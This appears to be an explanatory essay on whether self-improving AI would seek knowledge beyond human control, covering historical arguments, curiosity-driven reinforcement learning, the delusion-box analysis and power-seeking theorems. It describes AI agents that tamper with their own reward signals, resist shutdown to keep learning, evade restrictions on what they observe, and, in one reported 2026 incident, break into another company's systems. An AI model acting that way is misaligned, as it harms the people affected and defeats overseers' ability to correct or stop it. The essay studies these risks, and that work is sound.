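# Would self-improving general AI pursue creativity and knowledge beyond human control?

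## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system designs a better version of itself, that version designs a better one, and so on, with people doing less and less of the work. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about the idea since the 1950s. Some hoped it would solve most scientific problems. Others, and sometimes the same people, feared that a general AI that could improve itself and was driven to discover and invent would act in ways nobody could foresee, correct or stop.

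The fear bundles together several claims that call for different kinds of evidence:

1. A general system can keep improving itself.
2. It will seek knowledge or novelty.
3. That search will conflict with what people wish.
4. People will be unable to stop it.

The conclusion requires all four claims to be true, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 6%, and at 90% each it rises to about 66%. If any claim is false, this particular worry fails, but others remain. For example, a machine that never improves itself can still do harm if its owner gives it a badly chosen goal.

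### The claims and their terms

*Self-improvement* means that a system changes its own code, weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it responds), tools or memory to perform better, or helps to build a better successor. It is *recursive* when each improved version is also better at making the next one, as when a machinist uses a lathe to cut the parts of a more precise lathe. In the full form of recursive self-improvement, no human takes part. A *general system* can learn and carry out most kinds of intellectual task, while a *narrow system*, such as a pocket calculator, is competent in only one or a few domains.

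A ceiling on machine intelligence would make the first claim false. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, took that possibility seriously. He wrote that machines might turn out "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and for other work that needs a huge memory and only a little intelligence, but he thought the odds were against a ceiling. His editor added in a note that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good machine would make slow progress on them. Another difficulty is defining "better". In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, an interview from October 2026, the Harvard law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that each new AI might have the job of refining that definition. Its descendants could then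 differ a great deal from their ancestors, and for the same reason the process could be hard to start.

The second claim is about goals. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some outcome, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that works its way round the furniture until the floor is clean. An agent doesn't need feelings. Good considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and added that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. A *final goal* is what an agent seeks for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it seeks because it helps with something else. For someone travelling to see a friend, the visit is the final goal and getting a train ticket is an instrumental one.

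Knowledge could be a goal of either sort. *Intrinsic motivation* is a reward that a system gives itself for learning or for novelty, apart from any outside task. The everyday case is a child who takes a clock apart although nobody asked. One way to measure learning is *information gain*, the expected fall in a system's uncertainty from an observation, in bits:

information gain = uncertainty before − expected uncertainty after

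With *n* equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits. If a set of keys is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, the uncertainty is 3 bits. Asking someone whether the keys are in the top four drawers halves the possibilities whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. Opening a single drawer gains about 0.54 bits on average, because seven times in eight it leaves seven drawers to search.

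*Creativity* means producing things that are both new and valuable by some standard, like a dish that a cook improvises from leftovers and that guests ask for again. An *open-ended system* keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Popular music is an example, but the static on an untuned television is not, because it teaches the viewer nothing even though it is always new. The second claim fails if capable systems search only as far as an assigned task requires. It holds if designers build the drive in, or if knowledge is so useful for other purposes that most agents would pursue it anyway.

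A machine can conflict with human wishes without being hostile. Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that some safety researchers worry less about machines that attack people than about machines with projects of their own "for which we might be in the way". A more ordinary source of conflict is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated measure while missing what the designers wanted. A call-centre worker does this by hanging up on difficult customers to earn a bonus for short calls. The third claim fails if the search for knowledge uses little that people need, or if designers can make human wishes part of what the system aims at.

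*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their wishes, even if they still have the controls meant for doing so. The fourth claim fails if people notice trouble early enough, have a means of intervening that still works, and are willing to use it. Zittrain thinks people might be able to reverse course even after machines begin to improve themselves, but might refuse to because the benefits would be so hard to give up. He also reported the sceptical complaint that if a superintelligence can outwit its makers "by definition", the argument may be assuming its conclusion.

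### Breadth, goals and the power to change oneself

People have broad abilities, goals and the capacity to change themselves, which is probably why discussions of intelligent machines tend to assume that these traits arrive together. Machines can easily have one without the others. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue a passage, has great breadth, but if it answers one question and stops, it has little that could be called a goal. A homing missile has a goal but no breadth, and it can't alter itself. The checkers programs of the 1950s adjusted their own play but could only play checkers.

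The four claims depend on these properties to different degrees. The first requires both self-modification and breadth, because designing a better AI system takes many skills. The second and third are about goals. The fourth depends on all three, and it becomes more plausible as breadth increases, since a system that can only play checkers has no representation of an off switch. So evidence that a system is broad is not evidence that it has goals, and we can learn little from a program that rewrites itself within one small domain about one that could redesign itself completely.

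### From Lovelace to Good

The debate starts with Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If that were true of all machines, there would be little reason to worry about AI pursuing creativity and knowledge beyond human control.

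The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in several ways. She had no evidence of a machine that could originate anything, but the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it mimic any other digital machine, including one that did. To the complaint that machines never do anything really new, he replied by asking who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by his teachers. He also said that machines constantly surprised him, usually because he had done his calculations in a hurry or not at all. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Elsewhere in the paper, he addressed the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He replied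 that failing to find the laws behind some behaviour does not show that there are none. As an example, he described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

The program also happens to show how cheaply a machine can be unpredictable. It doesn't settle the matter of creativity, because a stream of unpredictable numbers is worth nothing to anyone. Good had a better example a decade later: a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image and needs no extra construction. He thought some such proofs better than those the programmers would have found for themselves. (Pappus of Alexandria had found this one in antiquity, so whether it counts as new depends on who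 is looking.)

Turing also described machines that learn. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He expected programs to observe the results of their own behaviour and modify themselves accordingly. He recognised that this seems paradoxical, because a machine whose behaviour is completely described by fixed rules should not be able to change its rules. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules that govern learning stay fixed. Full recursive self-improvement would allow a machine to revise the governing rules too.

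Alan Turing was not alarmed in 1950, and offered consolation to readers who hoped that machines could not think because the consequences would be dreadful. But a year later he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He also said in 1951 that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they ought to feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

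Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made the first extended case that originality in machines is dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His evidence was a checkers program from IBM. A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. IBM's learning version also paused to review past games and work out which weights went best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

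A programmer who loses to his own checkers program still controls it, because he can turn it off. Wiener argued that an off switch may not be enough, because machines work so much faster than people that an operator may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. In his industrial example, a factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use such machines had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really want. He also wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," and so saw a contradiction in wanting a helper that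 is both clever and obedient.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September of the same year. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules.

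The two men were partly arguing about different things. The bottle factory has no will either; it does what it was told, and its owner finds out too late that he asked for the wrong thing. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener attributed the danger of computers getting the upper hand to "intellectual laziness", a human failing. Samuel's reply does count against the second claim, at least in the version where a machine acquires curiosity spontaneously. But if a machine can have subsidiary intentions, it matters how far they can stray from the original instruction, a question the later literature on instrumental goals takes up. Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to all the good that computers had done. That record is decent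 evidence against expecting an early disaster, but weak evidence about machines far more capable than those of 1981.

The idea of machines that design better machines owes most to Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1962 he had a plan for getting a machine to design a better one: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a baby and then of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. He guessed that this would happen by 1978. He also noted that a "selfish" machine might not want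 to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything again. The argument leaves out how large each improvement would be, and an explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly. If every redesign yields half the gain of the one before, an endless series adds up to only twice the first gain.

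Good also attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* stops just before it. The fourth claim depends heavily on this condition, which is odd because it makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation. Good nevertheless opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early, and he admitted that he could not guess what principles its successors would work on.

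For most of the time since, this remained a subject for thought experiments. It became a practical question in 2026, because AI companies were giving their own systems a growing share of the work of building the next ones, and because leaders and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers began to warn publicly that their systems were slipping out of human control. The warnings became harder to dismiss that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that the incident showed systems exceeding the bounds of their training in surprising ways, particularly when they faced problems that had no solution. The systems also communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. He did not take this to mean that a catastrophe was imminent, and said that anyone with a firm timetable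 for recursive self-improvement struck him as "deluded or selling something".

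## How can a machine be built to want knowledge or novelty?

Designers can give a machine a drive for knowledge with ordinary methods, so the second claim does not depend on curiosity arising by itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards those that bring more. The reward usually comes from outside, as when a chess program gets a point for a win. To make the program curious, its designers calculate some or all of the reward from how well the program predicts what it sees, or from how much it has learned. The program "wants" knowledge only in the sense that it picks the actions it estimates will raise its reward.

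The difficulty is deciding what to reward. Researchers have tried rewarding surprise, progress in compressing data, and bits of information gained. The formulas look alike, but a small change in them can turn a machine that explores into one that keeps watching static on a television.

### Surprise and the noisy television

The oldest proposal makes the reward out of error:

reward = distance between what the program predicted and what it observed

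The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, dates this version to 1990. If the program predicts with probabilities, the usual measure of its error is surprise, in bits:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability the program had assigned to what it then saw. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and a six on a fair die carries about 2.6 bits.

Large prediction errors show where a program's picture of the world is poor, so a program that seeks them out will go where it has a lot to learn. That helps most when outside rewards are rare, as in a maze with a single prize at the exit. Two later versions became standard references. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues published a predictive model in which large prediction errors earn an intrinsic reward, as *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) explains. In 2018 Yuri Burda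 and colleagues introduced random network distillation, where one network learns to imitate another whose weights are random and never change. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so its error measures novelty. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that both methods can handle large or continuous environments but require extra networks, which add a lot of complexity at the scale of a language model.

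Rewarding surprise is a problem because some things are unpredictable even though there is nothing in them to learn. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 90% of the time. The chance of heads on the first flip is 70%, halfway between 50% and 90%. Heads would carry 0.51 bits of surprise and tails 1.74, so the expected surprise of that flip is 0.88 bits.

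Only a small part of that is learning. Before the flip, the uncertainty about which kind of coin it is comes to 1 bit. Heads lowers the chance that the coin is fair to 36% and leaves 0.94 bits of uncertainty. Tails raises it to 83% and leaves 0.65 bits. So

information gain = 1 − (0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.65) ≈ 0.15 bits

The remaining 0.73 bits of surprise are luck.

Now there is a second coin, which the program knows is fair. Each flip carries one bit of surprise but yields no information gain. A program that maximises surprise on its next flip will choose this coin, because 1 is more than 0.88, even though it has nothing left to learn from it. The problem is much worse with a screen of static. If the screen has a million dots, each black or white at random, every frame carries a million bits of surprise, more than any real discovery could. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

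### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's solution, which he dates to 1991, was to reward improvement in the predictions instead of the errors themselves. His general theory describes this as data compression. Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which the original can be recovered, and any regularity in the data makes that possible. His example is Newton's law of gravity, which takes little code but greatly shortens the record of many falling apples.

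A program built on this principle stores everything it has done and seen. A compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to write that history down. Whenever it finds one, the program gets a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

reward = *L*(old compressor, history) − *L*(new compressor, history)

where *L* is the length in bits of the compressed history. A separate learning algorithm then picks the actions that it expects to lead to more savings.

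Imagine that the program sees the digits 0 and 1 alternate a thousand times. Until it notices the pattern, it needs 2,000 bits to store the digits. Afterwards, "repeat 01 a thousand times" might take 50, so the program gets a single reward of 1,950 bits and nothing more for looking at the pattern again. It never gets a reward for random digits, because no compressor can shorten them. Schmidhuber compares an agent that stays in the dark with one that faces a screen of white noise. Both are boring, because the dark is already completely predictable and the noise is completely unpredictable, so the agent can't get better at compressing either.

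He presents the same principle as a theory of creativity. He calls something beautiful to an observer if it has a short description given what that observer already knows, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. Interestingness is proportional to ∂*B*/∂*t*, the rate at which beauty *B* changes. On this view, artists, scientists and comedians all make or find things with a regularity that someone has yet to notice.

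This account elegantly explains why a joke is less funny the second time, but it is incomplete as a definition of creativity because "valuable" comes to mean only "compressible in a new way by this observer". Schmidhuber deliberately excludes other sources of value, such as the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day. A machine could therefore be highly creative by his measure while producing nothing useful to anyone. He also assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, and says this assumption ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

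### Information gain

Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist, approached the problem using the theory of ideal agents. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which considers every world a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and acts to get the most reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to prove things about what a perfectly rational agent would do. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau gave such an agent no outside reward, only the goal of exploring its world as well as possible.

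The agent starts with a huge set of hypotheses about how the world works, and each observation may rule some of them out. In the 2011 version, its utility is

*u*(*h*) = −*ρ*(*h*)

where *h* is everything the agent has done and seen, and *ρ*(*h*) is the total weight, by the agent's initial beliefs, of the hypotheses that are still consistent with it. The agent does best by ruling out as much as it can. This works in a deterministic world, in which each hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome for each action, so that an unexpected outcome always eliminates something. In a world with real randomness, the old problem returns. Orseau admitted as much in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he said that the 2011 agent might mistake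 noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired this by rewarding the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

*u* = *H*(*w* before) − *H*(*w* after), with *H*(*w*) = −Σ *w*(*ν*) log₂ *w*(*ν*)

where *w*(*ν*) is the agent's current confidence in hypothesis *ν*. This is the coin calculation again, with every computable world in place of two kinds of coin. The expected gain from an observation can also be written as

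expected gain = Σ *w*(*ν*) × KL(*ν* ‖ *ξ*)

where *ξ* is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by confidence, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of predictions is from another. For the mystery coin, the "fair" hypothesis is 0.13 bits away from the average prediction and the "90% heads" hypothesis is 0.17 bits away, which again gives about 0.15.

By this formula, an experiment is worth doing when the remaining hypotheses predict different outcomes. An agent learns nothing from static, because every reasonable hypothesis predicts that it is random. Orseau and his co-authors prove that their agent does not treat noise as information, that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it never takes, and that it avoids traps it cannot escape.

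Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, tested simplified versions of these agents in simulated ten-by-ten grids. When he put a source of random signals next to the starting square, two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched it. The information-gain agent ignored it. Over 50 runs in a grid with some randomness but no such source, the information-gain agent visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable squares in 200 steps, while the other two averaged 86.9% and 72.7%.

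The knowledge-seeker's score fell to 77% when Aslanides gave it a narrower set of hypotheses, in which the only unknown was the location of a dispenser. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action had zero value and it moved at random. What a knowledge-seeker explores therefore depends on which questions are left open by the hypotheses its designers choose.

### Which agents would fool themselves?

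A reward for knowledge might also solve a problem that affects other goals. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper from 2011, give the example of a robot whose designers reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon discovers that it can do both by turning in circles. A cleverer agent might find a more drastic shortcut and tamper with its own senses. Ring and Orseau represent this with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to show it anything it likes. They then consider four ideal agents, three of which use the box:

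- **The reinforcement learner** receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward for ever. If it expects to earn half the maximum by honest work, it will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- **The goal-seeker** gets its utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to get there sooner. If the real goal takes ten steps and a convincing forgery takes three, anything above a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough to tempt it.
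- **The prediction-seeker** gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something perfectly predictable, and thereby blinds itself.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box. It already knows what it would tell the box to show, so the forged observations would teach it nothing about the world outside. Orseau told MIRI that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", and that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

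Ring and Orseau argue for most of this but do not prove it. Their claim about the knowledge-seeker strictly applies only to a version that already knows how its environment works, though they expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn this. Their agent judges each possible future by how much it would really know in it. In practice, a typical curious program is a reinforcement learner that receives a curiosity score as its reward. If such a program could access the stored score, it might have the same reason to tamper with it as any other reinforcement learner.

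A machine that fooled itself would not be harmless, either. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. The only remaining threat to a reinforcement learner with a delusion box is then a change to the code that receives the reward. Under the conditions they set, its best strategy is exactly that of an agent built only to survive. The knowledge-seeker must also prevent the environment from modifying it, since a modified agent might stop choosing informative actions. But it does not become a pure survival agent, because staying intact is not enough to teach it anything.

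### What this means for control

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it behaves as designed. It isn't clear that this would make the AI easier to control.

A machine can finish an ordinary task, and a knowledge-seeker can also run out of work if its world is simple enough. However often it flips the mystery coin, for example, it can expect to learn at most 1 bit in total about which kind of coin it is. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that a class of information-gain rewards falls to zero once an agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. The real world is unlikely to be that simple. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can refute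 it, and there is a similar hypothesis for every later date. An agent that takes enough such possibilities seriously will never be completely certain, although it may gain very little from further study.

People would also lose a means of influence. Whoever controls a reinforcement learner's reward can change its behaviour by changing what it is rewarded for. A knowledge-seeker's reward comes from its own beliefs, so people could only restrict what it observes, and it would have a reason to get round the restriction. A convincing fake world could keep it busy at most until it understood the fake, because it could then learn more from the real world.

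A knowledge-seeking agent could also have a reason to avoid being shut down. In the MIRI interview, Orseau described a trap as a situation in which the agent's observations would be the same whatever it did, and said that a knowledge-seeker would give no value to actions that led there. Being switched off for good fits that description. The agent would prefer to stay on if it expected to learn more that way, even without a fear of death or an explicit instruction to protect itself.

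Finally, the formula rewards only what the agent learns. If two experiments are equally informative and one of them destroys a town's water supply, both score the same unless the damage affects what the agent can learn later. Designers could add a penalty for harm, but they would then have to define harm, and they would lose the simplicity that made knowledge attractive as a goal.

These conclusions apply to an ideal agent whose only final goal is knowledge. They apply much less strongly to a system in which curiosity is a small addition to some other reward, which is how researchers use it in language models.

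### Curiosity in today's language models

Developers train language models to reason partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or programming tasks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that the model usually gets feedback only on its final answer, not on the steps towards it. The model can then settle on one way of solving problems before trying better ones. A curiosity bonus is meant to keep it trying other approaches.

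Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, calculate the bonus from how improbable the model finds its own answer:

*B* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*oₜ*)

where *T* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and *p*(*oₜ*) is the probability that the model gave to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. An answer that the model finds unusual gets a larger bonus. On its own, this would be a terrible goal, because a string of gibberish is very improbable. So they put a ceiling on the bonus that depends on the task reward *r*:

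total reward = *r* + min(|*r*|/*κ*, *αB*)

The designers choose *κ*, which sets the bonus's ceiling, and *α*, which sets its scale. If *κ* is 4 and a correct answer earns 1 point, the curiosity bonus is at most a quarter of a point. If a wrong answer earns 0, it gets no bonus, however original it is. *CDE* uses a second signal, the disagreement among several "critics", networks that estimate how much reward to expect.

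Other designs keep curiosity secondary in different ways. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) presents a method called IMAGINE, which adds an exploration bonus only after calculating each answer's advantage, roughly how much better it did than expected. This order preserves the comparison of answers by their results while still steering the model towards varied strategies. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* looks for a bonus that reflects the model's own understanding of an answer but doesn't need the extra networks used in random network distillation.

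It is debatable whether any of this counts as curiosity, and Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that it does not. A bonus like the one in *CDE* measures whether the model's output is varied, but a model can vary its output without learning anything about the world. They say that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and retain what it has learned once the text is no longer in its input. To be curious in an open-ended way, it must also choose its own questions.

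The paper's example is an agent that studies a new material. One version thinks up various hypotheses, tests them in no particular order, and adds the failures to its notes. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment that best tells them apart. Only the second is curious by the paper's standard, and it works much like Orseau's information-gain agent. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, and the standard comes largely from the tradition he founded, so it isn't surprising that newer methods fall short of it.

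Language models do learn during a conversation, in that their predictions improve as they read more, even though their weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy their first two conditions, but argue that the model does not choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the text drops out of its context window (the amount it can take in at once). Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) show theoretically, in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, that none of the rewards they consider, which are built from the predictions of a model that learns in this way, can in general identify true information gain within a finite number of steps.

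A few experimental systems come closer. WorldLLM keeps a set of plain-language hypotheses about its environment, revises them as it observes, and chooses its actions by intrinsic reward alone. Amayuelas and colleagues report that the old prediction-error reward worked best in WorldLLM, and that a reward based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery records how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to decide what to investigate next. It picks its own questions, but people supply the datasets.

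None of today's leading models is publicly known to have been trained with knowledge or novelty as its final goal. The bonuses in *CDE* and IMAGINE are meant to help a model find more correct answers, and *CDE* explicitly prevents its bonus from dominating the task reward. Companies do not publish every detail of how they train their models, so outsiders cannot rule out that some use similar bonuses or something stronger. Amayuelas and colleagues caution that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, we can say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. They suggest offering the agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and checking whether it consistently prefers the one that would teach it more.

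## Would a machine seek knowledge and power without being built to?

A machine can seek knowledge without a curiosity bonus, because knowledge helps with almost any other goal. So do money, computing power and staying switched on. If most goals give a capable agent a reason to want these things, the second claim could hold without anyone building a machine to seek knowledge.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2012. A superintelligent machine whose only final goal was to calculate digits of π would have a reason to stay on, because it couldn't calculate anything if somebody turned it off. It would also have a reason to keep its goal, because it would produce fewer digits if somebody gave it a different one. More computers or a better algorithm would let it produce more digits,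 so it would have reasons to acquire resources, do research and improve itself. A machine whose goal was to cure malaria or make paperclips could reason in the same way.

The thesis of *instrumental convergence* is that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same instrumental ones. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, gives Bostrom's list of these as self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also holds that a machine of any intelligence could have any final goal. Together, these ideas imply that a superintelligence would probably not care about people, but could use the matter in their bodies and might see them as a threat. Bostrom concluded in 2014 that catastrophe was the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

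### How much is it worth knowing?

An agent that wants knowledge only as a means will often stop looking for it. Suppose it must choose between option A, which yields 10 for certain, and option B, which yields 30 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. B is worth 7.5 on average, so if the agent knows nothing more, it should take A.

Now let it find out in advance how B will turn out. A quarter of the time it learns that B will pay, and takes the 30. The rest of the time it takes A. On average it gets

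0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15

which is 5 more than it would have got without looking. The agent should therefore pay anything up to 5 for the answer. Once it has the answer, further inquiry into B is worth nothing.

Less reliable information is worth less. A test that is right 80% of the time, however B turns out, raises the average payoff to 12.5 and so is worth 2.5. The agent might then pay for another test, but no series of tests can be worth more than 5 in total. If A paid 40, even a perfect forecast of B would be worthless, because the agent would take A whatever it learned.

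An agent that values knowledge as a final goal has no such stopping point. Finding out about B gains it 0.81 bits, even if A pays 40 and the answer makes no practical difference. Afterwards it can investigate why B fails so often, or turn to something else. It stops only if it no longer expects to learn anything.

Gallow even describes a case in which an agent would give up paperclips to avoid learning something. A flawless predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if he foresaw that it would later hand one back. If the agent learns the prediction, it will see no point in handing one back. He will have foreseen that too, so it will end up with nothing. On one standard theory of rational choice, the agent should give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hand one back, and keep the other 9. The case is contrived, and an agent that could bind itself to a plan in advance wouldn't need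 to give up the 90, but it is an exception to the idea that a rational agent always prefers to know more.

### Research without an end

Much of the work people want from AI is open-ended, unlike a single choice between A and B. The task "do better research" is never finished, because each result leads to new decisions about what to try next, and each decision makes some new information worth having. If an agent faces a new A-or-B choice every day, and looking reduces its payoff by 1, it will look every day for as long as it runs, and gain 4 on average each time. An observer might struggle to tell it from an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake.

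So an open-ended task can remove the overall stopping point, but some limits remain. The agent will still ignore facts that don't affect its decisions. If the cost of looking rises to 6, it will stop, whereas a pure knowledge-seeker would continue because it has no better use for its resources. A manager can also restore the stopping point by asking for the best result obtainable in a week for $1,000. That works if the agent treats the budget as part of the task rather than as an obstacle.

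A task with a definite end can be just as dangerous. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) recall that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined asking a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The machine has only one problem to solve, but nobody knows how much computing that would take, so it might rationally turn the whole planet into computers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) quotes a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask an AI to cure cancer as fast as possible. The AI reads all the medical literature, thinks of millions of possible drugs, and gives everyone on Earth tumours because that is the quickest way to test them.

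Russell's machine doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, and would presumably stop experimenting once it had a cure. It is dangerous because its only objective is to find that cure as quickly as possible. An agent with endless curiosity that gave proper weight to people's health would be much safer.

### The power-seeking theorems

All these arguments rest on examples, and sceptics suspected that the examples projected human ambition onto machines. Turner and his co-authors tried to show mathematically that the tendency comes from the structure of the world rather than from human psychology.

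The model represents the world as a finite set of states. Each state has a reward and a set of actions the agent can take to reach other states. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. The question is what we could predict about such a policy if we knew the states and where each action leads, but not the rewards.

Their answer depends on the phrase "most reward functions". A reward function here is a list of numbers, one for each state, and the numbers in any such list can be shuffled among the states. "Most reward functions favour going right over going left" means that, whatever list you start from, at least as many of all its possible shuffled versions favour right as favour left.

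Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or enter a room and settle in one of two corners, and only where it ends up matters. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Switching off gets the 3 in two of them and a corner gets it in the other four, so staying on is best twice as often as switching off. The count would be the same for any three different numbers. With 99 places to settle instead of two, staying on would be best in 99% of the possible assignments.

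The proof relies on symmetry. Mathematically, "off" is just another place to stay for ever, like a corner. For every set of rewards that makes "off" the best place, swapping the rewards of "off" and the left-hand corner produces a set that makes that corner best. Each set that favours "off" is therefore matched by one that favours staying on, and the sets that make the right-hand corner best are additional cases in favour of staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, with some conditions on how the paths connect. If the options on one path include a relabelled copy of the options on another, most reward functions favour the path with more options.

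They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. E stands for the average. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

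The result also applies to Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others, so avoiding the ghosts is best under most reward functions, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's real score.

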